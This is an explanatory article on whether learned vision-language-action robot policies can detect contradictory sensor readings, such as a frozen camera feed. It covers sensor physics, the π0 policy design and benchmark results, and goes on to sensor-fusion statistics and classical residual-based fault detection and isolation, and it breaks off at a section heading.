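# Can Learned Robot Policies Notice When Their Sensors Contradict Each Other?

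## How robots sense, and how learned policies turn readings into motion

A robot policy is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Engineers used to write that rule by hand, and in much of industry they still do, but many research groups now train a neural network instead. The most general of these networks are vision-language-action (VLA) policies. These start as models trained on images and text, and are then trained further to turn camera images and a written instruction into motion. A robot usually carries several sensors, and sometimes their readings cannot all be true, because one sensor has failed, its data are out of date, or someone is feeding it false signals. Older control systems are often designed to compare readings with one another. A standard VLA policy has no component for this, so only experiments can show whether it can notice a conflict.

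Suppose a robot arm on a table is told to put a bowl on a plate. A scene camera on a stand views the whole workspace, a wrist camera sits near the gripper, and a sensor in each joint measures that joint's angle. Just after the arm starts moving towards the bowl, the scene camera's data link fails and keeps delivering copies of the last good picture on schedule. The joint sensors now show that the gripper has moved twenty centimetres, while the picture still shows it at its starting place.

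The controller could stop, slow down, or ignore the scene camera and finish the job with the wrist camera and the joint sensors. Each of these may be right in some setting, but all of them depend on first establishing that the readings conflict, and the last also requires identifying which reading is unreliable. The frozen picture doesn't reveal the error on its own, because it is sharp and well lit and was accurate a second ago. Detecting the error requires comparing the picture with something else, such as the joint angles, the wrist camera's view, or the run of identical frames that came before.

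When a camera image stops updating but a typical VLA policy keeps receiving the old one, the policy treats it as current, computes a movement from it and its other inputs, and sends that movement to the motors. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this fault in simulation in *Blackout vs. Freeze* and found that the task usually fails. They attribute the interrupted updates to ordinary sensor or communication failures.

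### What the sensors measure

A joint encoder reads the angle of one joint, usually from an optical or magnetic pattern that turns with the shaft. The angles and the known lengths of the arm's segments together fix the position of the hand. For a flat arm with two segments of lengths l₁ and l₂ and joint angles q₁ and q₂, the hand is at

x = l₁ cos q₁ + l₂ cos(q₁ + q₂),  y = l₁ sin q₁ + l₂ sin(q₁ + q₂).

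An angle sensor can contradict a camera even though the two measure different things. Roboticists call the robot's measurements of itself proprioception. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones as the position, velocity and torque of each joint, the position and orientation of the hand, and the gripper's opening and force.

Inertial sensors measure motion without any outside reference. *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) explains that a gyroscope measures angular velocity, and an accelerometer measures a force that combines the sensor's own acceleration with gravity. Software adds up the angular velocities to get orientation, removes gravity, and adds up the accelerations twice to get position. This makes small errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of b becomes a position error of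 ½bt² after t seconds, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute.

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction, but an ordinary camera does not measure distance directly. LiDAR measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. A receiver for a satellite positioning system, such as GPS, times radio signals from satellites at known positions. It needs at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. LiDAR and satellite positioning matter mostly for vehicles. A table-top arm typically has joint encoders and one or more cameras.

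### Two routes from readings to motion

The classical approach has separate stages. A state estimator combines the readings into a best guess about named quantities, such as the positions and speeds of the hand and the bowl. A planner computes a path from that guess, and a controller calculates the motor torques that keep the arm on the path. Because the estimator holds explicit numbers and a model of how they change, it can predict what each sensor should read next, and an engineer can monitor the gap between prediction and reading (the residual). These pipelines have a reputation for breaking in situations their designers didn't foresee, and Xu and colleagues cite that brittleness as one reason VLA policies were developed.

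A VLA policy replaces the estimator and the planner. The bottom of the controller stays. According to the survey by Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, nearly all policies of this kind output a target position, 5 to 50 times a second, and a fixed servo loop running at up to 1,000 times a second turns it into torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) + Kd × (target velocity − measured velocity),

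where Kp and Kd are constants that an engineer set in advance. The measured angle in this formula comes from the joint encoders. So the evidence that would expose the frozen camera is always somewhere on the robot, even where the policy does not receive it. The servo loop has no access to the camera, though, and simply drives the arm to whatever target the policy has set.

Above the servo, a VLA policy such as π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, processes the frozen picture. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes this policy in detail. The policy's image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a token, here a list of numbers in the same format that the network uses for words. It does the same with the wrist camera's picture. These tokens and the words of the instruction then enter the language backbone, a transformer with about three billion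 parameters that was previously trained on images and text. In each layer, the transformer updates each token's numbers using information from other tokens, a process called attention.

A single linear layer converts the joint angles into their own token, and a smaller set of weights called the "action expert" (300 million parameters) processes it. The joint token and the tokens for the coming actions can attend to the picture tokens, but not the reverse. The backbone therefore encodes the picture of the arm without any information from the joint sensors about the arm's position. The picture and the angles are first combined inside the action expert, which outputs only motion.

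The motion itself starts as random numbers. The action expert refines them in ten small steps, each of the form

A ← A + 0.1 × v(A, o),

where A is the block of future actions, o stands for everything the policy has just received, and v is the direction of improvement that the network computes. On a desktop graphics card the whole passage from three camera images to a block of actions takes 73 milliseconds. Nowhere along the way did the designers provide a number for how well the picture fits the joint angles. Training could still have produced something inside the network that does the same work.

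Other policies take in joint data differently. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that write the joint data as text in the prompt, place it among the image and word tokens, or send it straight to the action module. In most designs, images take up far more of the input than joint data does. *VLA Foundry* (Mercat, Keh and colleagues, 2026) builds a language model, then extends it to images and then to robot actions. In one reported set-up, eight images fill 512 tokens of an input that averages 549.

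### The block of actions between two looks

The block of actions is called an action chunk. π0 predicts 50 actions at a time, and the robot carries out the first part of them before the policy receives new readings. Arms that take 20 commands a second carry out 16 actions, or 0.8 seconds of motion. Physical Intelligence's other robots, which take 50 commands a second, carry out 25 actions, or half a second. Suh and colleagues used shorter stretches in their camera-fault experiments, 0.25 seconds for one policy and 0.4 for another. Zhang and Deng describe the policy as blind during the executed part of a chunk. If something bumps the arm, only the servo loop responds, and it holds the commanded positions whether or not that is sensible. Likewise, a camera that freezes halfway through a chunk doesn't affect the robot's motion until the policy receives new readings.

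Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that widely used policies often receive only the latest one or two frames. Their experiments, on four simulated and two real tasks, suggest that this short memory is the main reason it helps to execute long chunks of actions without a new observation. Human demonstrators act partly on what happened earlier, and a policy that sees only recent frames cannot reproduce that behavior from moment to moment. Committing to a longer stretch of motion compensates for the missing history. When policies had enough history, those that took a new observation after every action did best.

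A policy that receives only a single frame from the scene camera cannot distinguish a frozen picture from a scene in which nothing is moving. A policy with a few seconds of history would at least receive the suspicious run of identical images. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that with longer histories, a network that learns by imitation may start to continue its own recent motion instead of responding to the scene.

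### Learning by imitation

The usual training method is behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through a task many times, often by remote control, and a recorder stores what the sensors registered at each moment along with what the person made the robot do next. The network then learns to reproduce the second from the first. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the standard objective for VLA policies, which as a loss to minimise reads

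L(θ) = −E[ log π(A | o, ℓ; θ) ].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, o for the sensor readings, ℓ for the instruction and A for the actions the person chose. π is the probability the network assigns to those actions, and E is the average over all recorded moments. The penalty is 0.69 if the network gives the person's action a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of one in a hundred.

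OpenVLA, an open-source policy, divides the range of each of its seven output numbers into 256 bins and learns to pick the right bin, much as a language model learns to pick the next word. π0 instead uses the squared error between the direction of improvement v that the network computes and the direction from the random numbers to the person's actions. Both losses compare the policy's actions with the person's, and neither measures whether the sensor readings were consistent with one another.

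Imitation learning has a well-known weakness that matters when sensors start to fail. The network is trained only on situations that the demonstrators got into. A small error at run time takes the robot slightly outside those situations, which makes the next output a little worse, and the errors compound.

### LIBERO and the policies in the experiments

Most experiments on VLA policies with faulty sensors use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots learn one task after another, and other researchers adopted it as a general test. Three of its four suites have ten tasks each, and each varies one thing: where the objects are (Spatial), which object to move (Object), or what to do with the objects (Goal). The fourth has 100 mixed tasks, ten of them long. In every Spatial task, the robot must put the correct one of two visible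 bowls on a plate, and the bowls differ only in location. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, and the simulator checks success automatically by testing conditions such as whether the bowl is on the plate.

A simulator suits this research because the experimenter can replace one camera's image with an old one and leave everything else unchanged. In Suh and colleagues' set-up, policies receive a scene image, a wrist image, the instruction and, optionally, eight proprioceptive readings: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and two for the fingers. The policies return seven numbers, for movement, rotation and the gripper.

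Four policies come up again and again:

- OpenVLA, which *OpenVLA* (2024) introduces, has seven billion parameters, learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations, and turns one camera image and an instruction into one small movement at a time.
- π0 takes two or three images, the instruction and the joint angles, and produces chunks of 50 actions.
- π0.5, its successor, first generates a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the actions for it, and it has cleaned kitchens in homes that were absent from its training data.
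- GR00T, from the chip maker NVIDIA, joins a vision-language model to a separate action module that receives the robot's state directly, as *GR00T N1* (2025) sets out; NVIDIA (2026) released the version in the camera-fault study, N1.7, in April 2026.

### Policies that receive no joint data

OpenVLA has no proprioceptive input, no memory of earlier frames and no second camera. If its one camera freezes, the old picture contradicts nothing else the policy receives, so the network cannot detect the fault from its input. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents a later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, that can take joint data. π0.5 can also accept proprioception, but Suh and colleagues note that the version its makers released for LIBERO does not use it, and they name several other VLA policies that do not support it. With two cameras and no joint data, some conflict remains in the input,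 but it is harder to find because the network would have to infer the hand's position from the wrist view and compare it with the scene view.

Designers have some reason to leave out joint data, or proprioception. Zhao and colleagues trained otherwise matched versions of π0.5 on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. The policy succeeded 54.6 percent of the time without proprioception. Five ways of adding it raised that rate by between 1.1 and 3.1 points, and the statistical interval excluded zero only for the largest gain. They also cite work in which joint data did harm because policies treated a task as complete based on their own internal progress, even though the camera showed that it had failed. Dropping proprioception therefore makes little difference to performance when the sensors are healthy, and ordinary benchmark scores do not measure the loss of proprioception as a cross-check.

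### Faults and spoofing

The frozen camera in the story was a fault, meaning an unintended error in a sensor, motor or data link. In spoofing, someone deliberately makes a sensor report something false, for instance so that a satellite receiver computes the wrong position for a vehicle. A policy will respond the same way to an old picture whether it comes from a broken link or an intruder, because the input is identical.

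Faults and spoofing tend to produce different false readings. A failing camera link produces errors unrelated to what the joint sensors measure, so the two will usually conflict eventually. A spoofer with enough access can choose false values that agree with the other sensors, or shift a reading so slowly that each step looks like ordinary error. A detector that catches every frozen camera in a test may therefore still miss a careful spoofer.

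## The difference between contradictory and noisy readings

Two working sensors almost never agree exactly. Suppose a robot arm's joint sensors place the gripper 40 centimetres from the base, while software that locates the gripper in the scene camera's image places it at 46 centimetres. Both values contain random error, or noise, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre for the joint sensors and 2 centimetres for the camera. The 6-centimetre gap could come from noise, or the camera could have frozen. To decide, an engineer needs a rule for how the readings should relate and an estimate of how much noise alone can make them differ.

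### Consistency relations and residuals

Both sensors measure the same true distance s. The joint reading is s plus one error, and the camera reading is s plus another. Nobody knows s, but subtracting one reading from the other removes it:

r = camera reading − joint reading = camera error − joint error.

The rule that r should be zero, apart from noise, is a consistency relation, which is an equation or rule that readings must satisfy together if they are all true. The value r is its residual. Engineers call such an equation an analytical redundancy relation, which *An Integrated Framework for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Hybrid Systems* (2013) defines as a constraint that contains only observable variables. A computer can therefore evaluate r while the robot is running, without knowing where the gripper really is.

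A useful relation also has to hold whatever the robot is doing. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) describes an older controller that compared each sensor with an internal estimate of the arm's position. The controller biased that estimate towards the goal, so the gap between sensor and estimate jumped when the goal changed suddenly and could grow when a collision held the arm in place, even though every sensor was working. The paper's new version keeps the goal out of the estimate.

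A contradiction is a violation of a consistency relation too large or too persistent to be ordinary noise. For a numerical relation, the test of size is

|r| / σ > k,  with σ = √(σ_joint² + σ_camera²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of r when both sensors are healthy and their errors are independent, and k is a chosen threshold. Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010), in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid*, treat two estimates as contradictory when the square of this ratio exceeds a threshold set by the user. They argue that such a choice is unavoidable because a fault can't otherwise be distinguished from a rare event.

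Some relations are logical rules with no numbers in them. For these, *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes a contradiction as an observation that conflicts with the description of a system if all components are assumed to be working correctly. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a small logic circuit whose observed values could not occur together if its gates were working. Assuming that every component is broken removes any contradiction, so a contradiction shows only that the readings, the description and the assumption that all components work can't all be right, and identifying the faulty sensor takes further evidence.

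### A gap of six centimetres

In the gripper example, σ is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 centimetres, so the gap is 2.7 combined standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap at least this large occurs by chance in about 0.7 percent of checks. The gap counts as a contradiction if k is 2.5 but not if k is 3.

At a rate of 0.7 percent, a robot that made 20 independent checks a second would meet such a gap about every seven seconds even when nothing was wrong. Raising k to 4 lengthens the interval between false alarms to roughly 13 minutes, but then only gaps above nine centimetres count.

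Checking whether the gap persists helps more. Averaging over ten independent checks reduces the noise in r to 0.71 centimetres, so an average gap of six centimetres would be 8.5 standard deviations. But real errors are rarely independent. Bochardt and Uhlmann point out that changes in temperature or vibration can cause errors that last from one measurement to the next.

Some offsets persist even after calibration. In *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots* (2019), researchers verified the model of a humanoid's arm and calibrated the robot's camera, but the model still didn't quite match the real robot. They suspected small errors in the model's parameters and slack in the motors. A test that averages over enough checks will flag a harmless offset like this one, so it needs a margin for imperfect models as well as for noise.

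### What averaging does to the conflict

The usual way to combine two measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so that the more precise one counts for more. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, give the standard formulas. For the gripper, the joints get a weight of 0.8 and the camera 0.2:

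0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.412 metres.

This is a perfectly plausible position, and a controller that receives only this number has no way to learn that the sensors were six centimetres apart. The stated uncertainty makes matters worse. The variance of the combined estimate is

σ_joint² σ_camera² / (σ_joint² + σ_camera²),

which gives a standard deviation of 0.89 centimetres, better than either sensor alone. The gap appears nowhere in the formula. Had the camera put the gripper at 0.86 metres, the average would be 0.492 metres with the same 0.89 centimetres attached. And if the camera was right in the original case, the average is off by 4.8 centimetres, more than five of its own standard deviations.

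Bochardt and Uhlmann describe covariance union, an alternative for conflicting estimates. It produces a single position with an uncertainty wide enough to be valid whichever sensor is correct. For the gripper, it gives 0.433 metres with a standard deviation of 3.4 centimetres. This estimate is much less precise, but its greater uncertainty reflects the conflict, and a controller could respond by slowing down.

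Merging can also hide a conflict inside a robot's estimate of its own body. *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection* (2018) reproduces the rubber-hand illusion on a robot. People experience this illusion when someone strokes their hidden hand and a visible fake hand at the same time. The robot's software first settled on the correct arm position, but its estimate of the hand's position drifted towards the fake arm after synchronised touch and visual stimulation began.

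### Whether two signals share a cause

Weighted averaging assumes that both measurements come from the same source. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, modelled an observer who weighs that assumption before relying on it. Their setting was a flash of light and a burst of sound that may or may not come from the same place. Let C = 1 mean one source and C = 2 mean two. The noisy seen and heard positions are x_V and x_A, and p is the probability of a common source before any evidence. Bayes' rule then gives

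P(C=1 | x_V, x_A) = p P(x_V, x_A | C=1) / [p P(x_V, x_A | C=1) + (1 − p) P(x_V, x_A | C=2)].

The observer uses this probability to mix two estimates of where the sound came from:

estimate = P(C=1 | x_V, x_A) × merged estimate + P(C=2 | x_V, x_A) × estimate from hearing alone.

In the gripper example, suppose the two readings share a cause 99 percent of the time, and an unrelated camera reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within one metre. The probability of a common cause is then 98 percent when the readings are six centimetres apart, 75 percent at eight centimetres and 7 percent at ten. The camera shifts the joint-based estimate by about 1.2 centimetres at the two smaller gaps, but by only 0.15 centimetres at the largest. If the readings shared a cause only 50 percent of the time, the probability of a common cause at six centimetres would be 33 percent. How strongly a given gap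 suggests a contradiction therefore depends on how reliable the robot is.

People seem to behave much like this. Körding and colleagues had 19 volunteers report where they saw a flash and heard a sound, each at one of five positions across 20 degrees. With four adjustable parameters, the model explained 97 percent of the variance in the averaged responses, while a model that always merged the signals explained 56 percent. In data from an earlier experiment, people also reported whether the two signals had one cause. When they perceived two causes, they pointed slightly away from the light. The model reproduces this as a selection effect, since people tend to infer separate causes on just those trials where noise has pushed the heard position away from the seen one.

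In *Neural dynamics of causal inference in the macaque frontoparietal circuit* (2022), Qi, Fang and colleagues trained three monkeys to reach for a target with a hidden arm while watching a virtual arm rotated away from the real one. The virtual arm's influence on their reaches grew with the mismatch up to about 20 degrees, then levelled off or shrank. Just after blocks of mismatched trials, the monkeys' reaches with no visible arm were more scattered, which suggests that the conflict had made their sense of arm position less precise, an effect that averaging the two readings would not have. In *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (2023), a humanoid robot called iCub showed a similar shift, relying mainly on vision when the mismatch was small and entirely on its joint readings when it was large.

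The main idea of the 2007 model has held up better than some of its details. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested 15 people over 3,000 trials each and found that sensory noise is lowest straight ahead and rises towards the sides, whereas the original model assumed it was constant. A camera's error can also vary across its view, and a single σ for the whole workspace would then make the test too strict in some places and too lax in others.

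In *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) added the same calculation to existing sound and image models that estimate where a sound comes from. In two thirds of the test cases, the source was outside the camera's view. Always merging the sound with the nearest suitable object in the picture raised the average direction error from 30.4 to 61.5 degrees, while first weighing whether the two had a common cause brought it to 29.5. A simple rule that merged them only when their directions lay within 20 degrees of each other brought it to 29.6, so most of the benefit came from having any check at all.

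Lee and colleagues also tested a network trained on sound and images together, with no explicit check. For visible sources, its error was 19.1 degrees, compared with 16.6 from sound alone and 13.8 with the causal calculation. They conclude that joint training did not teach the network an effective way to decide when to merge the two. But the joint network had a lower overall error than the causal method (22.2 against 24.2 degrees) and judged whether a source was in view almost as accurately (74 against 76 percent).

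Körding and colleagues' model applies only partly to faulty sensors. It assumes that the light and the sound are both real, so when they have separate causes, the observer can still locate the sound by hearing. When a robot's camera and joint sensors give different positions for the same gripper, either or both readings could be wrong.

### Value, time, calibration and existence

*Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (Beddar-Wiesing and Bieshaar, 2020) divides inconsistent data into spurious data from failing sensors, late or out-of-order data, and conflicting data. For robots, it helps to sort contradictions by what the readings disagree about, because a six-centimetre gap between readings can have several causes.

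The simplest kind of contradiction is a contradiction in value. Both readings are of the same quantity at the same moment, and one is wrong, for instance because a joint encoder has slipped.

In a contradiction over time, each reading was true when the sensor took it. An arm moving at 0.3 metres per second covers six centimetres in 0.2 seconds, so a picture 0.2 seconds old produces the whole gap without any measurement error. A consistency relation for a moving arm must therefore compare readings from the same instant, which requires accurate time stamps. If the camera freezes, the gap changes as the arm moves and disappears if the arm returns to where it was when the picture froze.

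A frozen camera is harder to detect when the arm is really waiting and nothing else moves, because the frozen picture agrees with both the joints and the scene. The residual is zero, so there is no contradiction even though the camera has failed. Comparing successive pictures may still reveal the fault, because electronic noise usually makes a real camera's frames differ slightly even when nothing moves. This check doesn't work in a simulator that renders pictures without noise.

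Calibration is the set of stored numbers that link one sensor's measurements to another's, such as where the camera stands. *PAIR* (2026), which concerns policies that cope with changes of viewpoint, writes the link as

T_CE = T_BC⁻¹ T_BE,

where T_BE is the gripper's position and orientation relative to the robot's base, T_BC is the camera's, and T_CE is the gripper's as viewed from the camera. The gripper's appearance depends largely on T_CE. Two pictures can therefore look alike although the gripper is in different places, if the camera has moved too.

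Suppose someone bumps a camera one metre from the gripper and turns it by 3.4 degrees. The gripper's apparent position shifts by six centimetres. The image and the joint angles are still accurate, but the stored camera pose is now wrong. This case fits the definition of a contradiction if the stored pose counts as a reading.

Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, review evidence that brains tend to adapt to small, lasting mismatches between senses by gradually adjusting how they interpret one or another. The researchers propose that this happens mainly when the signals seem to share a cause. A robot that adapted this way would respond correctly to a bumped camera, but with a slowly failing encoder or a deliberate, gradual deception, it would remove the mismatch that could reveal the problem.

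Sensors can also disagree about whether an object exists, in which case there are no two numbers to subtract. When a robot faces a clean glass door, a camera may show the frame and handle while most of the LiDAR's laser light passes through the pane and returns from the wall behind. Both readings are true, but they would violate a rule that every visible object must return a laser echo. That rule is false for glass, so it was never a consistency relation. Adding an exception for glass fixes this, but a LiDAR that has stopped detecting real obstacles could then go unnoticed wherever the exception applies.

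### How often healthy cameras and LiDAR disagree

Disagreement over whether an object exists is common in ordinary driving. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, using nuScenes, a set of recordings from cars with six cameras and a LiDAR. They ran one detection network on the camera images and another on the LiDAR data, then checked which of them found each of 187,544 human-annotated objects. The last column of the table below is the sum of the two columns before "Neither".

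| Objects | Both (%) | Camera only (%) | LiDAR only (%) | Neither (%) | Exactly one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 31.0 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 24.9 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 34.5 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 | 32.7 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 | 31.1 |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 23.9 |
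| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 22.6 |

Forty-five percent of the objects found by either network were found by only one, so an alarm that went off at every such mismatch would be useless. Even within ten metres, where the sensors do best, the networks disagreed about nearly a quarter of the objects. Beyond 50 metres they disagreed less often, but mostly because both missed the object.

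The pattern largely follows from how the sensors work. A traffic cone reflects few laser pulses, so the camera network alone found 16.8 percent of cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks. Camera-only detections were most frequent between 10 and 30 metres, where laser points are already sparse and the image is still sharp enough to show small objects. LiDAR's advantage over the camera was larger behind the car, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rear camera's wider lens.

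These rates reflect the two networks as much as the sensors. When Cao and colleagues used weaker camera networks, the share of pedestrians that only the camera network found fell from 13.7 percent to as little as 6.4 percent, though it always stayed above the share for cars. The count also leaves out detections of objects that weren't there. A detection had to overlap the annotated box by a set amount, so a network that found an object but badly misplaced it could count as having missed it. Some of the apparent disagreements over whether an object exists may therefore be disagreements over its position.

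The mismatches are partly predictable, so a consistency relation can take them into account. For cars within 30 metres that returned at least 50 laser points, both networks detected the car 89 percent of the time. If the camera network misses such a car, that is some evidence of a problem, whereas it is normal for the LiDAR network to miss a distant cone. A single miss is still weak evidence, because 11 percent of these nearby cars were missed by at least one network. A monitor would need to find several such misses in quick succession before noise became an unlikely explanation.

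## How classical methods detect a faulty sensor and identify it

When a camera and the joint sensors give gripper positions six centimetres apart, subtracting one from the other reveals the conflict but not which sensor is wrong. To find out, classical fault diagnosis uses another value, predicted by a model of the robot. Quamar and Nasir (2024), in *Review on Fault Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control Scheme for Robotic Manipulators*, divide fault diagnosis into detection (whether something is wrong, and since when), isolation (which component is at fault) and identification (what kind of error it is, and how large). According to their history of the field, early robots carried spare motors and sensors, but engineers later turned to mathematical models, partly because the duplicates added cost and complexity.

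Classical methods follow much the same procedure on any robot. A computer uses a model of the robot's motion to predict each sensor reading, subtracts the prediction from the real reading, and tests whether the difference, called the residual, is larger than noise can explain. When there are several residuals, the pattern of large and small ones indicates which component is faulty.

### From a model to a residual

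Take a gripper that moves along a straight line, with a check every T = 0.05 seconds. Let s(k) be its true distance from the base at check k, v(k) the speed that the controller commands, and y(k) the camera's reading. If the motors carry out their commands,

s(k+1) = s(k) + T v(k),  y(k) = s(k) + noise.

The unknown s cancels if the computer takes the difference between two camera readings n checks apart and subtracts the distance that the commands should have produced in between:

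r(k) = y(k) − y(k−n) − T [v(k−n) + … + v(k−1)].

This is a parity relation, a consistency relation that covers a window of time. Suppose the camera freezes while the arm moves at 0.3 metres per second. The commands move the arm 1.5 centimetres between checks, but the camera reading stays the same. With 2 centimetres of camera noise, the difference between two healthy readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 centimetres, so a single check can't distinguish the missing motion from noise. After ten checks, or half a second, the missing motion is 15 centimetres, which is 5.3 standard deviations.

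Real robots have many joints and sensors, so engineers use matrices. In the form that *Replay Attack Detection Based on Parity Space Method for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives, Y stacks the readings in the window, U stacks the commands, x is the robot's unknown state when the window opens, and E is noise:

Y = H₀ x + H_u U + E,  r = Z (Y − H_u U),  with Z H₀ = 0.

H₀ and H_u come from the model. The condition on Z removes the unknown state, as subtracting the older reading did for the gripper. (With n = 1, H₀ is the column (1, 1) and Z is the row (−1, 1).)

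An observer is a simulation that runs alongside the robot and corrects itself a little after every reading. For the same gripper,

r(k) = y(k) − ŝ(k),  ŝ(k+1) = ŝ(k) + T v(k) + L r(k),

where ŝ is the simulated position and L, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The general version is r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k), with x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k). The matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how commands change it and how the sensors measure it. According to *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026), every residual of this kind amounts to filtered readings minus filtered commands. A parity residual is also built from readings and commands, but it uses only those in a fixed window.

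The choice of L strongly affects how long a sensor fault stays visible. If the camera suddenly acquires a constant offset, the observer's estimate gradually shifts to match it, and the residual is multiplied by 1 − L at each check. With L = 0.1, a six-centimetre residual falls to 0.7 centimetres within a second. Setting L to zero keeps the offset visible but also lets errors in the model accumulate. If the motors run 1 percent slower than commanded at 0.3 metres per second, the simulated gripper is five centimetres off after 17 seconds.

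### Removing commands and disturbances

A residual should respond to faults and ideally to nothing else. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, treats this for linear systems by writing the residual as the sum of its causes:

r = R_u u + R_d d + R_f f + R_w w.

Here u stands for the commands, d for disturbances of unknown size, f for faults and w for noise. Each R describes how the variable in its subscript affects the residual. The designer wants R_u and R_d to be zero, R_w to be small, and R_f to be nonzero for every fault. The designer can always make R_u zero, because the computer knows the commands and can subtract their predicted effect.

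Disturbances are harder because nobody knows their size. The designer does need to know where they act. Suppose something pushes sideways on the gripper of a straight arm with an unknown force F, 0.4 metres from the first joint and 0.2 metres from the second. The push adds 0.4F to the first joint's torque residual and 0.2F to the second's. If f₁ and f₂ are faults in the two motors,

r₁ = f₁ + 0.4F,  r₂ = f₂ + 0.2F,  so r₁ − 2r₂ = f₁ − 2f₂.

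The combined residual doesn't depend on the push. But it replaces two residuals with one and misses any pair of faults in which f₁ is exactly twice f₂. Varga notes that, in general, this approach can detect every fault only if the system has more measurements than disturbances.

In *Algebraic Fault Detection and Identification for Rigid Robots*, Lomakin and Deutscher (2019) applied the matrix version of this subtraction to a simulated SCARA, a common type of pick-and-place arm. An unknown force of about 10 newtons acted on the tool while faults of 10 newton-metres appeared in two motors. The method recovered the size of both faults after 0.033 seconds, regardless of the force. They tested only motor faults, though they expect that a similar method could handle sensor faults.

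### Finding the faulty part from a pattern

In the six-centimetre example, the joint sensors put the gripper at 0.40 metres and the camera puts it at 0.46. Suppose that adding up the motor commands from a known starting position gives 0.405 metres. The three estimates give three pairwise residuals, and a residual "fires" if it exceeds a threshold, here 0.05 metres. In the last three columns, 1 means the fault makes that residual fire and 0 means it does not.

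| Residual | Size now (m) | Fires now? | Camera fault | Encoder fault | Slipping joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera − joints | 0.060 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Camera − prediction | 0.055 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joints − prediction | 0.005 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each of these columns is a fault signature. Both residuals that involve the camera exceed their thresholds and the third does not, which matches the signature of a camera fault.

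If the encoder had failed instead, the joints might read 0.46 metres while the camera read 0.40. The joint reading would then differ from both the camera reading and the prediction, which would agree with each other. If a joint slips, the gripper actually falls short of where the commands should have taken it. The camera and the joint sensors might both put it near 0.34 metres, so only the two residuals that use the prediction fire.

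That last signature holds only if the encoder measures the arm itself. Many encoders sit on the motor, before the belt or gears. If the slip happens after the encoder, the motor turns as commanded, the encoder reading matches the prediction, and only the camera shows that the arm fell short. A camera fault produces the same pattern, so a robot that relied on the table would discard the camera reading, the only one that correctly shows the arm's position.

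Simultaneous faults can also be mistaken for a different fault. If the camera and the encoder both read six centimetres too far, their readings match each other but not the prediction, which is the same pattern a slipping joint produces. Varga shows that isolating any combination of simultaneous faults in a linear system requires at least as many measurements as faults and disturbances combined. The gripper doesn't meet this condition, because it has two measurements and three possible faults.

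A residual that fires is also stronger evidence than one that doesn't, because a real fault can be too small to cross the threshold. If the motor commands had predicted 0.415 metres, only the residual between the camera and the joints would have fired, and that pattern matches no column. A cautious diagnosis would then treat both the camera and the encoder as possibly faulty.

Ng, Frisk and Krysander (2020), in *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation*, follow this cautious rule and rule out a fault only when a residual that doesn't depend on it fires. In their simulated car engine, seven residuals, one per sensor, could single out only one of 11 faults. The researchers then searched 441 further residuals built from the same sensors and added the 14 most useful, which raised the number to five. Combining existing readings in new ways can therefore partly substitute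 for extra sensors, but for six of the 11 faults, at least one other fault remained a possible explanation.

### Thresholds and persistence

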